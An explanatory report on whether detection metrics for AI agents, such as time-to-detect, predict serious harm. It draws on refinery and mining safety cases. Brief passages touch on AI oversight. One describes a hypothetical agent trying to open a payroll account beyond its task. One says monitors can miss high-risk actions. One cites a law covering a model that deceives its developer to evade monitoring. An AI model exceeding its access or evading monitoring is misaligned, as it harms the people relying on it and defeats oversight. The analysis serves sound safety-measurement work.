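# Do detection metrics for AI agents predict serious harm?

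## What do time-to-detect and related metrics measure?

Detection metrics for AI agents measure how often and how quickly an organisation notices that one of its agents has made a harmful mistake, and how long it takes to stop the damage. The best known is time-to-detect. Most of these metrics come from computer security and the running of large online services, where teams time their responses to break-ins and outages. Organisations that run AI agents have adopted the metrics, and often treat a good figure as a sign that serious harm is unlikely.

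An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps through tools such as code, browsers or accounts. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as typically combining at least one generative AI model with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and lets it choose among actions. The notice concerns agents whose actions cause persistent changes outside the agent. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's mistaken answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have deleted a file or moved money, possibly with nobody watching.

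An incident is an event in which an agent's action causes harm or could have caused it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts only events that lead to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard" (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that laws and public incident databases also disagree about whether to count events that could have caused harm. Under the OECD's definition, an operator whose monitor stops every mistake before it causes harm has no incidents, and so no time-to-detect to report.

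### From onset to repair

A complete incident has an onset, a first observable sign, an alert, confirmation by a human, containment and repair. In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to merge duplicate records in its customer database and then email the month's invoices. The agent wrongly treats any two people with the same surname and postcode as one person.

| Time | Stage | What happens |
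|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | | The agent writes the bad rule into its plan |
| 09:10 | Onset | It merges the records of two strangers |
| 09:25 | First observable sign | Address conflicts pile up in a log that nobody is reading |
| 09:30 | | The agent emails an invoice to the wrong person, the first of 40 |
| 09:40 | Alert | A monitoring program flags the address conflicts |
| 09:55 | Human confirmation | An engineer reads the alert and agrees that something is wrong |
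| 10:10 | Containment | The last email in the queue goes out, five minutes after the engineer cut off the agent's access |
| 16:00 | Repair | The engineer finishes restoring the merged records from a backup |

Time-to-detect is the time from the start of an incident to the moment someone or something flags it, here 30 minutes. Time-to-contain runs from the same start to the moment the agent can do no further damage, here 60 minutes. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, writes it as a subtraction:

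time-to-contain = *t*(contain) − *t*(start)

Time-to-contain therefore includes time-to-detect. Of the hour in the example, 30 minutes passed before the alert, 15 while the alert waited for a human, and 15 while the engineer worked out what to do and the email queue emptied. A faster monitor could shorten only the first 30 minutes.

Containment is easy to record too early. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* defines containment as stopping an active attack from doing further harm, which cutting off access does not always achieve. A 2012 NIST guide to handling computer security incidents describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine. When defenders disconnect the infected computer, the contact fails, so the program overwrites the hard drive. In the invented case, a log that recorded containment at 10:05 would leave out five minutes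 of misdirected mail.

Time-to-detect can refer to very different intervals. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's work after each relevant use of a tool. The system took about 7 seconds to recognise an incident caused by a code-writing agent and about 12 seconds for an agent operating a browser, measured from the start of the check, just after the harmful step. In computer security, the usual measure is dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices. Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins, reported a median of 14 days for its 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of figure.

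### Detection rate, false alarms and coverage

An interval can be measured only for an incident that somebody eventually finds. To learn how many incidents go undetected, an operator needs ratios, which take longer to collect. The detection rate is the share of all incidents that the monitoring flags. The total includes incidents found late or not at all. Suppose the invented agent causes 12 incidents in a month. The monitor flags 8, a customer's complaint reveals another, an audit reveals one more, and 2 are never found. The detection rate is 8 out of 12, or 67%, but the company knows of only 10 incidents, so it will report 80%. The 4 that the monitor failed to flag are missed incidents, including the 2 found by other routes.

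Many incidents are discovered by those other routes. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. These figures exclude incidents that nobody discovered, so monitoring may catch a smaller share of all incidents than they suggest.

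A false alarm is an alert with no incident behind it. "False-alarm rate" can mean either the share of alerts that are false or the share of harmless runs that trigger an alert. Suppose a monitor raised 50 alerts in a month, 8 of them real, while the agent completed 20,000 harmless runs. Then 84% of the alerts (42 of 50) were false, but only about 0.2% of the harmless runs (42 of 20,000) triggered one. An engineer deciding whether to respond to an alert at night needs the first figure.

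Xiao and colleagues used the harmless-runs version and recorded no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. That is a good result, but the sample is small. If the true rate were 3.5%, a test of 85 tasks would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. At 20,000 runs a month, that rate would mean 700 false alarms. The browser agent also failed to finish 27 of its 35 safe tasks, so the test may have given the checks fewer chances to raise a false alarm than normal work would.

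A more sensitive monitor detects more real incidents but also raises more false alarms. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced NIST's 2012 edition, recommends tuning monitors until both false alarms and misses fall to "acceptable levels". Each organisation decides what is acceptable, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate measured alongside it.

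Monitoring coverage is the share of an agent's actions that the monitor can observe. If the invented company's monitor reads the database log but not outgoing mail, and emails make up 50 of every 1,000 actions, coverage is 95%. The other 5% contains the only actions that can't be undone. Because coverage counts every action equally, it can be high even when the monitor misses the actions that could do the most harm.

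### Where the clock starts

The example put the onset at 09:10, with the first wrong merge. Someone else could defend 09:00, when the bad rule entered the plan, or 09:30, when the first customer suffered. Teams also differ on what counts as detection, since an alert that nobody has read does not help much. Here are the resulting times-to-detect, in minutes, for one event and one set of logs:

| Clock starts with | Stops at the alert (09:40) | Stops at human confirmation (09:55) |
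|---|---|---|
| The bad rule (09:00) | 40 | 55 |
| The first wrong merge (09:10) | 30 | 45 |
| The first misdirected invoice (09:30) | 10 | 25 |

In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter on running large online services, time-to-detect runs from the start of the impact until an operator can see the incident. The team had to agree on definitions and on start and end times before it could measure anything. Courtney Nash, in a talk hosted by IT Revolution, calls incident duration "grey data" because it is fuzzy at both ends, and asks who decided when an incident started. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects reports of software failures, carries the same warning about start and stop times.

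Usually nobody can know the onset while the incident is going on. At 09:40 the engineer has an alert about address conflicts, but she finds the rule the agent wrote at 09:00 only later, when she reads its logs. If the company keeps no such logs, she never finds it. The onset could also be earlier than 09:00. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's failure as the end of a chain that can begin in its training data or standing instructions, and a flaw there may exist for months before it causes harm. So the onset in an incident record is a judgement, often made by the team whose performance it will be used to measure.

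GitLab, a software company, measures recovery from the moment customers first felt the impact, according to its public definitions, *Incident Metrics*. Staff often leave the field for that time blank, and the calculation then uses the time when someone declared an incident. Declaration normally comes after impact, so this makes the response look faster than it was. If the invented company declared its incident at 09:55 and left the impact field blank, it would record 15 minutes to containment for a failure that had been reaching customers for 40 minutes.

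On the European Commission's template for reporting serious AI incidents, reporters enter a start date, a detection date and an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template defines none of them. The end date might be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In Sidhu and colleagues' own template, reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This would let readers separate measured intervals from estimated ones, but two teams could still choose different starting points and both mark them as known. NIST gave a similar reason in 2012 for not comparing organisations by their incident counts: one organisation may treat as several incidents what another treats as one.

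### Severity

None of these metrics measures how severe an incident was. Severity depends on how large the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how far it spreads across people, systems or organisations. Harm is serious if it is large, irreversible or widespread.

NIST's 2012 guide rates an incident by its effects on services and information and by how recoverable it is. The recoverability scale runs from "Regular", where existing staff can predict how long the repair will take, to "Not Recoverable", with stolen data posted in public as the example. The invented incident includes harm at both ends of that scale. The merged records were back in order by 16:00, but strangers learned from the 40 invoices what other people had bought and where they lived, and no backup can undo that. In one set of Xiao and colleagues' trials, a coding agent deleted sensitive files 8 times. Their system detected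 all 8 deletions but could not restore any of the files.

Spread is harder to count when many customers run the same model. If a thousand companies use the merging agent and it adopts the same bad rule in each, that could count as a thousand minor incidents or one widespread one. Sidhu and colleagues list this question as unsolved. Each company's own incident log would show a small problem that staff dealt with promptly.

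Laws set their own thresholds for what counts as serious. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, also includes some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

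Establishing an incident's severity can also take longer than detecting it. Nelson and colleagues call judging an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of the response, and warn that a superficial investigation can leave the incident running on other machines nobody checked. An incident may be recorded as minor and detected in 30 minutes only because the investigation stopped too early.

### Describing, reducing and forecasting

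In safety work, a lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as deaths or money lost. A leading indicator measures something that should change before the harm does, such as the share of safety valves that pass inspection.

Time-to-detect is a lagging indicator of the incidents it times. A manager who takes a short time-to-detect as a sign that disasters are less likely next year is using it as a leading indicator, and that use needs its own evidence. People make three claims for detection metrics, and evidence for one does not support the others.

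The most modest claim is that the metric describes past response well. This requires a consistent definition of when an incident starts, accurate logs and a sensible summary of the results. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, argues that the usual averages are poorly suited to judging trends. Even a sound description may reveal little about how good the response was. NIST allowed for this when it wrote that incident data can measure a response team's success "(or at least the activities)".

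A stronger, causal claim is that improving the metric reduces harm. This can be false even when the metric is an accurate description. If the invented company moved its alert from 09:40 to 09:32, it would protect some customers from misdirected invoices, but not the one whose invoice went out at 09:30. If the agent had sent all 40 invoices in its first minute, the faster alert would have improved the metric without protecting any customers.

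For anyone worried about a catastrophe, the most important claim is that the metric forecasts serious harm, meaning that operators with better figures now will have fewer or smaller disasters later. The degree to which a metric does this is its predictive validity. A metric can have predictive validity even if improving it doesn't reduce harm. For example, slow detection might be associated with later disasters because understaffing causes both, in which case buying a faster alarm would improve the metric without reducing the danger. It is also possible for an improvement in the metric to reduce some harm without predicting disasters. Faster alerts might reduce the damage from merging errors every month but not help predict whether the agent will gain access to the payroll account.

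## Why did low injury rates give no warning of refinery explosions?

For years, oil companies treated a low rate of worker injuries as a sign that their plants were unlikely to explode. On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. Until then, the refinery's injury rate had been about a third of the industry average, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

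### Two sets of figures at Texas City

The explosion happened while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. The tower then overflowed into a pipe that ran down its side. Pressure in the pipe opened three relief valves, and the liquid poured into a drum whose tall stack was open to the air. It shot out of the stack, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire, most likely when an idling pickup truck backfired. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

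The injury rate is the number of injuries and illnesses that US employers must record, per 100 full-time workers per year. In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery told a visiting BP chief executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever".

BP also counted losses of containment, in which hazardous material escapes from pipes or vessels. These rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). BP set up this panel, usually called the Baker Panel, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging.

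A rise of 52% in two years is too large to be chance. If leaks happened independently at a steady 500 a year, about 19 years in 20 would have between 455 and 545 leaks. But these counts are not adjusted for exposure, the amount of activity in which a leak could occur. A refinery can also record more leaks because its staff have become more willing to report them. That explanation fits badly with the refinery's own 2005 safety plan, which warned that the site was not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". The equipment was also getting less reliable, and in 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for the time its equipment was available to run.

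Other warnings were more obvious. In March 2004 a furnace pipe ruptured, and the fire caused $30 million in damage. That September, hot water and steam burned three workers, killing two. The 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

The injury rate seems to have influenced BP's decisions even though BP had all this information. The best evidence comes from BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining, who said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because the injury rates had improved. Still, BP's refining leadership might have ignored a better indicator too, since it called for a 25% budget cut for 2005 after a year in which three workers had died.

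### What the inquiries concluded

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the very low injury rate had misled BP about process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. The Board listed BP's methods of measuring safety among the underlying causes, though it also found many other faults, including in maintenance, training, staffing and the design of the drum.

BP asked the Baker Panel to review safety management at all five of its US refineries, not to establish what had caused the explosion. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at all five. BP's 2005 safety report on refining tracked eight figures, four on injuries or vehicle accidents and four on the environment. BP had leak counts, but managers combined much of the data as they passed it up the company, which made the trend at any one refinery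 harder to see.

The British safety regulator had already criticised BP for judging its major hazards by lost-time injuries, after three accidents at the company's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. BP agreed, and wrote that such figures could "provide a false sense of security".

The US regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on workplaces where they were high. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures. It promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account when choosing where to inspect. But from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal OSHA did not conduct any planned refinery inspections of the comprehensive kind it had designed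 for such plants. The Baker Panel did not think BP's reliance on injury rates was unusual, and pointed out that these were the only figures OSHA made companies track.

### Longford and Deepwater Horizon

The same pattern had appeared at Longford, a gas plant run by Esso in Victoria, Australia. On 25 September 1998, pumps stopped, which cut off the flow of hot oil and left a heat exchanger extremely cold. When hot oil returned, the metal cracked (The Chemical Engineer, *20 years on from Australia's infamous gas explosion, what have we learned*). The explosion killed two workers and seriously injured eight, and the accident affected about 1.4 million households (Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*).

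Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who had been an expert witness at the inquiry, told a conference that Esso had judged its safety by the rate of injuries that led to lost working time, and had cut that rate effectively to zero (Hopkins, 2003). He said operators routinely ran the plant with its alarms active, until the alarms no longer meant much to them. The plant was detecting abnormal conditions all the time, but the injury rate gave managers no reason to ask what the operators did about them.

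The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and injuring 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Company executives had flown out to the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time injuries (EHS Today, *CSB*, 2012). At Texas City, too, contractors had just returned to the trailers from a lunch celebrating their injury record.

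BP and Transocean, which operated the Deepwater Horizon rig, had both recently had what safety engineers call precursors, events that could have led to a serious accident but stopped short of one. *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) describes one from December 2009, when oil and gas flowed up a well onto another Transocean rig in the North Sea. A safety device sealed the well and nobody died. Transocean wrote an advisory about it but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon crew, according to slides by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. On 8 March 2010, that crew was slow to respond to signs that oil or gas was entering their well. BP investigated only the geology, to lose less drilling time. The slow response was on record six weeks before the disaster, but a near-miss that hurts nobody does not change the injury rate.

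The three cases prove that a low injury rate does not rule out an explosion. But investigators studied these sites because they had exploded, and many plants with equally low injury rates presumably never will. Finding out whether explosions are any less common where injuries are rare would take data from many sites, including those that had no accident.

### Why the injury rate and the danger can move apart

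Injury rates can be expected to have only a weak connection to explosion risk because they mostly reflect control of other hazards. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) emphasizes this distinction between kinds of hazard. Most injuries and deaths at work come from falls, trips, crushing, electrocution and vehicle accidents, so an injury rate is mainly an indicator of personal safety. A major-hazard indicator measures control over the rare events that can kill many people or destroy a plant. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by the injury rate among an airline's staff.

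A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 full-time workers records 20 injuries in one year: 19 from falls, cuts and vehicles, and one from a leak of hot liquid. Its injury rate is 1.0 per 100 workers. The next year, a safety campaign reduces the everyday injuries to 14, but worn pipes cause twice as many leaks, which injure two people. The rate drops to 0.8, so managers see a 20% improvement even though the danger from the pipes has doubled.

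The two kinds of hazard also have different barriers, meaning the safeguards that keep a hazard from causing harm. Handrails and seat belts cannot stop a tower from overfilling. At Texas City, a level gauge and an alarm were supposed to do that, and either could fail many times before anyone got hurt. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range that the gauge could measure, and in nearly half, it had stayed there for over an hour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators did not report these startups and managers did not look for them in the computer records. In the terms used for AI agents, these were missed incidents, although the control system held the data needed to find them.

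At Texas City, a 2002 study found excellent personal safety alongside deficiencies in maintenance, training and leadership. Maintenance spending had dropped by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and a cut like that is likely to cause corroded pipes before it causes falls. Consultants who interviewed the workforce just before the explosion heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. At some other companies, good management may prevent both falls and explosions, which would make a low injury rate at least weak evidence of a safe plant.

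The injury rate may have described everyday safety fairly well. The Baker Panel thought that BP managed personal safety relatively well, although the exact rate is hard to trust because workers feared reporting injuries and a bonus scheme rewarded low figures. The serious mistake was using the rate to predict the risk of explosions.

### "Lagging" and "personal" are different problems

The Baker Panel's second explanation was that BP had relied on lagging, after-the-fact indicators when it needed leading ones. Hopkins thinks the Panel partly confused this distinction with the one between personal and process safety. BP did rely on lagging indicators, such as injuries that kept people away from work, but in his view they were useless for predicting explosions because they measured personal safety.

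His examples show that the two distinctions are independent:

| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | How often, or how promptly, safety audits take place | Injury and fatality rates |
| Major hazards | Share of equipment overdue for inspection | Fires, explosions and losses of containment |

If BP had replaced its injury rate with a leading indicator of personal safety, such as the number of audits of ladder use, it would have learned no more about its towers and pipes. The count of leaks, a lagging indicator by the Panel's definition, rose for two years before the explosion. The main measure the Panel recommended was also a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries. Hopkins concludes that the Panel accepted lagging indicators as long as they were the right kind.

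The Panel was worried because major refinery accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so a company that waits for them will learn little, and too late. Hopkins accepts this but thinks the problem is that the accidents are rare. An indicator that counts events after they happen can still be useful if they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate.

A site that averages one major fire every ten years will have no major fire in about 90% of years. If the danger triples, it will still have none in about 74% of years, so its managers can learn almost nothing about the danger from a single year without a fire. Hopkins calls a related problem the "zoom effect". A regulator can use the fatality rate of a whole industry to judge safety because the industry has enough deaths to count. A single site may go many years without a death, so its managers have to measure something that happens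 more often.

### Which events to count

A 2006 guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, suggested what that something might be. Hopkins sorts the guide's indicators into three types, shown here with his examples about alarms and the nearest equivalents at Texas City:

| Type of indicator | Example | At Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| Safety activity done | Share of alarm tests completed on schedule | Overdue equipment inspections: 2,105 in 2002, 1,788 in 2004 |
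| Failures found in tests | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Staff did not complete the instrument checks due before the startup |
| Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail in normal operation | Losses of containment: 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 |

The guide was inconsistent about which of these indicators were leading. A failed alarm test was a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, but a lagging one where the guide distinguished inputs from outcomes. Hopkins thinks the label matters little as long as the indicator measures how well the barriers are working.

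By that standard he ranks failures in use highest. He relies on the "Swiss cheese" model, which pictures a plant's barriers as slices of cheese with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. If an alarm fails in use, a possible accident has already passed through at least one slice, so the plant has come closer to disaster. A late inspection is weaker evidence of danger, because the equipment may be working perfectly. But an inspection done on time offers little reassurance if half the equipment fails it.

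At Texas City, for example, the refinery's own figures show that overdue inspections fell by about 15% between 2002 and 2004, while losses of containment rose by 52%. The comparison is rough because the Baker Panel's breakdown for 2002 has gaps, but anyone watching only the inspection backlog would have thought the refinery was getting slightly safer. Another indicator of the same type did give a warning, as the share of process-safety tasks that staff closed on target fell from 95% to 79% over the same years.

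It is also easier to record an activity than to do it properly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Texas City staff had ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them. Hopkins gives the example of coal mines in China, where he says well over 10,000 miners were dying each year. If the mines held more safety audits but the death rate did not change, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

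His rule is therefore to start with the harm itself and, if it is too rare to count, move back along the chain of events that leads to it, but "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences". For a single refinery, that means counting leaks or alarm failures instead of explosions. If those are also rare, managers should look at test results, and then at whether the tests are taking place.

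A company needs people who investigate strange events as well as a set of rates, because some warning signs are too unusual to track as rates. Some time before the Longford explosion, part of the plant had become abnormally cold. Hopkins thinks Esso should have treated this as a warning, though a single event is no use as a performance indicator.

Hopkins supports counting failures in use with reasoning and examples, but he does not test his argument. He writes that improving such indicators "must enhance process safety", but whether it does depends on which failures they count. Most of the 607 losses of containment in 2004 may have been small leaks that could never have caused an explosion. The disaster began with an overfilled tower, so the leak count was at best a sign that the plant as a whole was deteriorating. A count of startups in which the liquid rose above the gauge's range would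 have tracked the actual danger much more closely. BP had the data for this count, and the events were common enough to calculate a rate.

### Which hazard does a detection metric sample?

For an organisation that runs AI agents, a detection metric could resemble either the injury rate or the leak count, depending on which incidents are in the log. Suppose that 11 of the 12 monthly incidents at the invented company described earlier are wrongly merged customer records, and one is an attempt by the agent to open the payroll account. The average time-to-detect would then mostly measure how quickly the company notices bad merges.

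The barriers also differ. A monitor that looks for address conflicts catches the merging errors, while a permission check protects the payroll account. If the permission check stopped working, the average time-to-detect could stay the same or even improve until the agent used the account. Following Hopkins, the company would count how often the permission check fails in use, or how often it fails in tests if it almost never fails in use. People need to know which hazard caused most of the incidents in the average before they take comfort from a good time-to-detect.

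## Do frequent minor accidents predict rare serious ones?

The belief that a site with few injuries is unlikely to have a disaster comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer who worked for an insurance company. In the 1930s, after analysing about 50,000 incidents, he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses in which nobody gets hurt (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*). Heinrich's triangle shows these numbers as layers, with the major injury at the top. If minor accidents do predict major ones, that helps safety managers, because minor accidents happen often enough to track.

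### Two readings of the triangle

The triangle can simply describe the ratio of minor to serious accidents in the past. Many people also take it to mean that minor and serious accidents come from the same underlying faults, which is often called the common-cause hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a company that cuts its minor accidents will cut its serious ones too.

The accident pyramid is roughly accurate as a description. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports that most countries' statistics show some kind of pyramid, with many mild accidents and few severe ones. The evidence for an exact ratio is much weaker. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so his numbers can't be checked, and Yorio and Moore cite research on medication errors that found no fixed ratio.

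But a pyramid is weak evidence of common causes. Most kinds of accident hurt people slightly more often than they hurt them badly, so adding together several unrelated kinds will usually produce a pyramid anyway. Here are ten years of accidents at a hypothetical factory:

| | Near misses | Minor injuries | Major injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, trips and cuts | 2,900 | 280 | 2 |
| Chemical leaks | 100 | 10 | 8 |
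| Total | 3,000 | 290 | 10 |

The totals exactly match Heinrich's ratio of 300 to 29 to 1. Suppose the factory then halves its slips, trips and cuts at every level of severity but does nothing about leaks. Over the next ten years, the expected number of minor injuries would fall by 48%, to 150. The expected number of major injuries would fall by 10%, to 9, whereas a manager who trusted the ratio would have expected about 5.

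US figures show a loosely similar pattern. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable injuries fell from 8.5 per 100 full-time workers in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016. It also reports that 5,190 people died at work in 2016, the most in eight years. The comparison is only suggestive, because the deaths are a raw count rather than a rate and people may have reported a smaller share of their injuries.

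### Injury rates at 1,086 chemical sites

A better test compares sites that had a major accident with sites that did not, which the inquiries into Texas City and Longford could not do. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) made this comparison for the United States, where facilities that store large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances must report serious chemical accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency. The study matched these reports to OSHA's injury records. The resulting data cover 1996 to 2000 and include 1,086 facilities, among them refineries, plastics makers, poultry processors and refrigerated warehouses.

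At 95 of the facilities, a chemical accident had injured someone. At 53, an accident had killed someone, caused at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment, or forced people to evacuate or take shelter. These 53 sites are the closest in the study to having had a disaster. They averaged 2.62 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, 24% lower than the 3.46 at the other sites.

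The gap is a case of confounding, because how hazardous a site's chemicals are affects both its injury rate and its risk of disaster. It is not evidence that injuries protect a plant from disaster. Elliott and colleagues gave each site one point for every doubling of a chemical's stock above its reporting threshold, added up across all its chemicals. Sites with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates (a rank correlation of −0.44, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Poultry processors, for example, had many injuries but low hazard scores, while petrochemical plants had few injuries but high scores. One likely reason is that very hazardous processes rely more on equipment and less on labour, so fewer people are exposed to injury.

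To see how this can produce a misleading gap, take 200 invented plants. Within each industry, every plant has the same injury rate, so the rate can't possibly help anyone guess which plants will have an accident:

| | Injury rate | Plants with a major accident | Plants without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poultry plants | 8 | 2 | 98 |
| 100 petrochemical plants | 2 | 10 | 90 |

Across all industries, the 12 plants that had a major accident have an average injury rate of 3.0, compared with 5.1 for the other 188. The plants with accidents therefore appear 41% safer by injury rate. This difference comes entirely from the mix of industries, because most of the 12 are petrochemical plants, which have lower injury rates.

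This kind of confounding can also hide a real warning sign. If the invented accident plants had injury rates 10% higher than other plants in their industry, their pooled average would be 3.3, still far below 5.1. An analyst who looked only at the pooled figures would miss that higher injury rates were a bad sign in both industries.

So Elliott and colleagues used a statistical model to compare sites with similar hazard scores. The apparent advantage of a high injury rate went away, leaving no statistically significant association in either direction. The p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real link, was .14 for chemical accidents that injured someone and .091 for the more damaging kind. Researchers usually want a value below .05. Separate analyses of 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers also found no significant link between injury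 rates and chemical accidents that hurt people. There were too few of the more damaging accidents to analyze them within each industry.

Elliott and colleagues found a hint that sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year had a higher risk of chemical accidents that injured someone. They therefore saw limited support for treating a high injury rate as a sign of a high risk of a major accident, but no support for treating a low rate as a sign of a low risk.

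The study could easily have missed a moderate link, though, because only 53 sites had major accidents. If the half of sites with more injuries had a 50% higher risk after allowing for hazard, the 53 would split about 32 to 21 between the halves. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about one time in six. A threefold difference in risk would give a split of about 40 to 13, which would have been much harder to miss, so the results are decent evidence against a strong link.

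The study is also limited as a test of forecasting because its injury rates and accidents come from the same five years, so some of the injuries happened after the accident they were supposed to predict. A site might have become more careful after a bad fire, which would lower its injury rate. A worker hurt in a chemical accident would also normally count in the injury rate, which could create a small positive link even if everyday injuries were unrelated to accident risk.

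### Injuries and deaths in construction

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) looked for a link between recordable injuries and deaths at ten construction companies. TRIR is the total recordable incident rate, the measure BP used at Texas City. The companies supplied monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked. The researchers fitted models to each company's data and found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths.

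They also found that a company's past injury rates barely predicted its later ones. Models built on past rates correctly estimated the later rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, and it took more than 100 months of data for past rates to have reasonable predictive power. This is because most companies have few injuries to count. If a company with 100 full-time workers has one recordable injury in a year, its rate is 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate is 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries the next year, its rate doubles, but this is still not good evidence that the underlying rate has changed.

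Hallowell and colleagues' result is strong evidence against using a company's monthly or yearly injury rate to judge its fatality risk. It is much weaker evidence for their conclusion that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, because an injury rate that is mostly noise would not closely track deaths even if both had the same causes.

There is also a problem with the size of the study, which the article gives as 3.26 trillion hours of work. Over 15 years, that would be about 109 million full-time workers a year at ten construction companies, which can't be right. It also doesn't fit the finding that the rate is mostly random. With that many hours and an injury rate of 1.0, the average company would record about 9,000 injuries a month, and chance would typically move the number by only about 1%. A total of 3.26 *billion* hours would make more sense, as it implies about 109,000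 workers and roughly 9 injuries per company per month. (The period is uncertain too: the summary of the original report, by Hallowell and colleagues (2020), mentions 17 years of data, but its methods section says 15.)

If the true figure is in the billions, the study had far fewer deaths to analyze than it would have had over trillions of hours. The article does not report the number of deaths or how large a link the analysis could have ruled out, so the "trillions of hours" figure does not prove that no link exists.

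### What came before deaths in mines

Yorio and Moore studied many more sites, 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012, and tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.37 means that one more incident of that type goes with 37% higher odds of a death the following year, and a ratio of 1.00 means no difference in the odds.

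| One more of these in a year | Odds ratio, each type alone | Odds ratio, adjusted for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each type of incident, taken alone, predicts deaths, as Heinrich would expect, but most of this relationship disappeared when Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, a measure of exposure. A mine with 500 workers will have more sprained ankles and more deaths than a mine with 5, even if both are equally safe. After the adjustment, an extra injury in either of the two middle categories, which together contain about 147,000 injuries, had almost no value for predicting the next year's deaths.

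The events in which nobody was hurt still predicted deaths, although near misses are the bottom layer of the triangle and, on a simple reading, should be the weakest sign. The explanation may be that US mines don't have to report every near miss. A miner who trips and gets up unhurt does not go in the database. Reportable events without an injury include unplanned roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, floods, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. About three-quarters of the 22,140 events in the study were falls of the roof or of the rock face. Yorio and Moore point out that these could easily have killed someone in different circumstances. They suggest, while calling it speculative, that disabling injuries and these events share more causes with deaths than ordinary injuries do.

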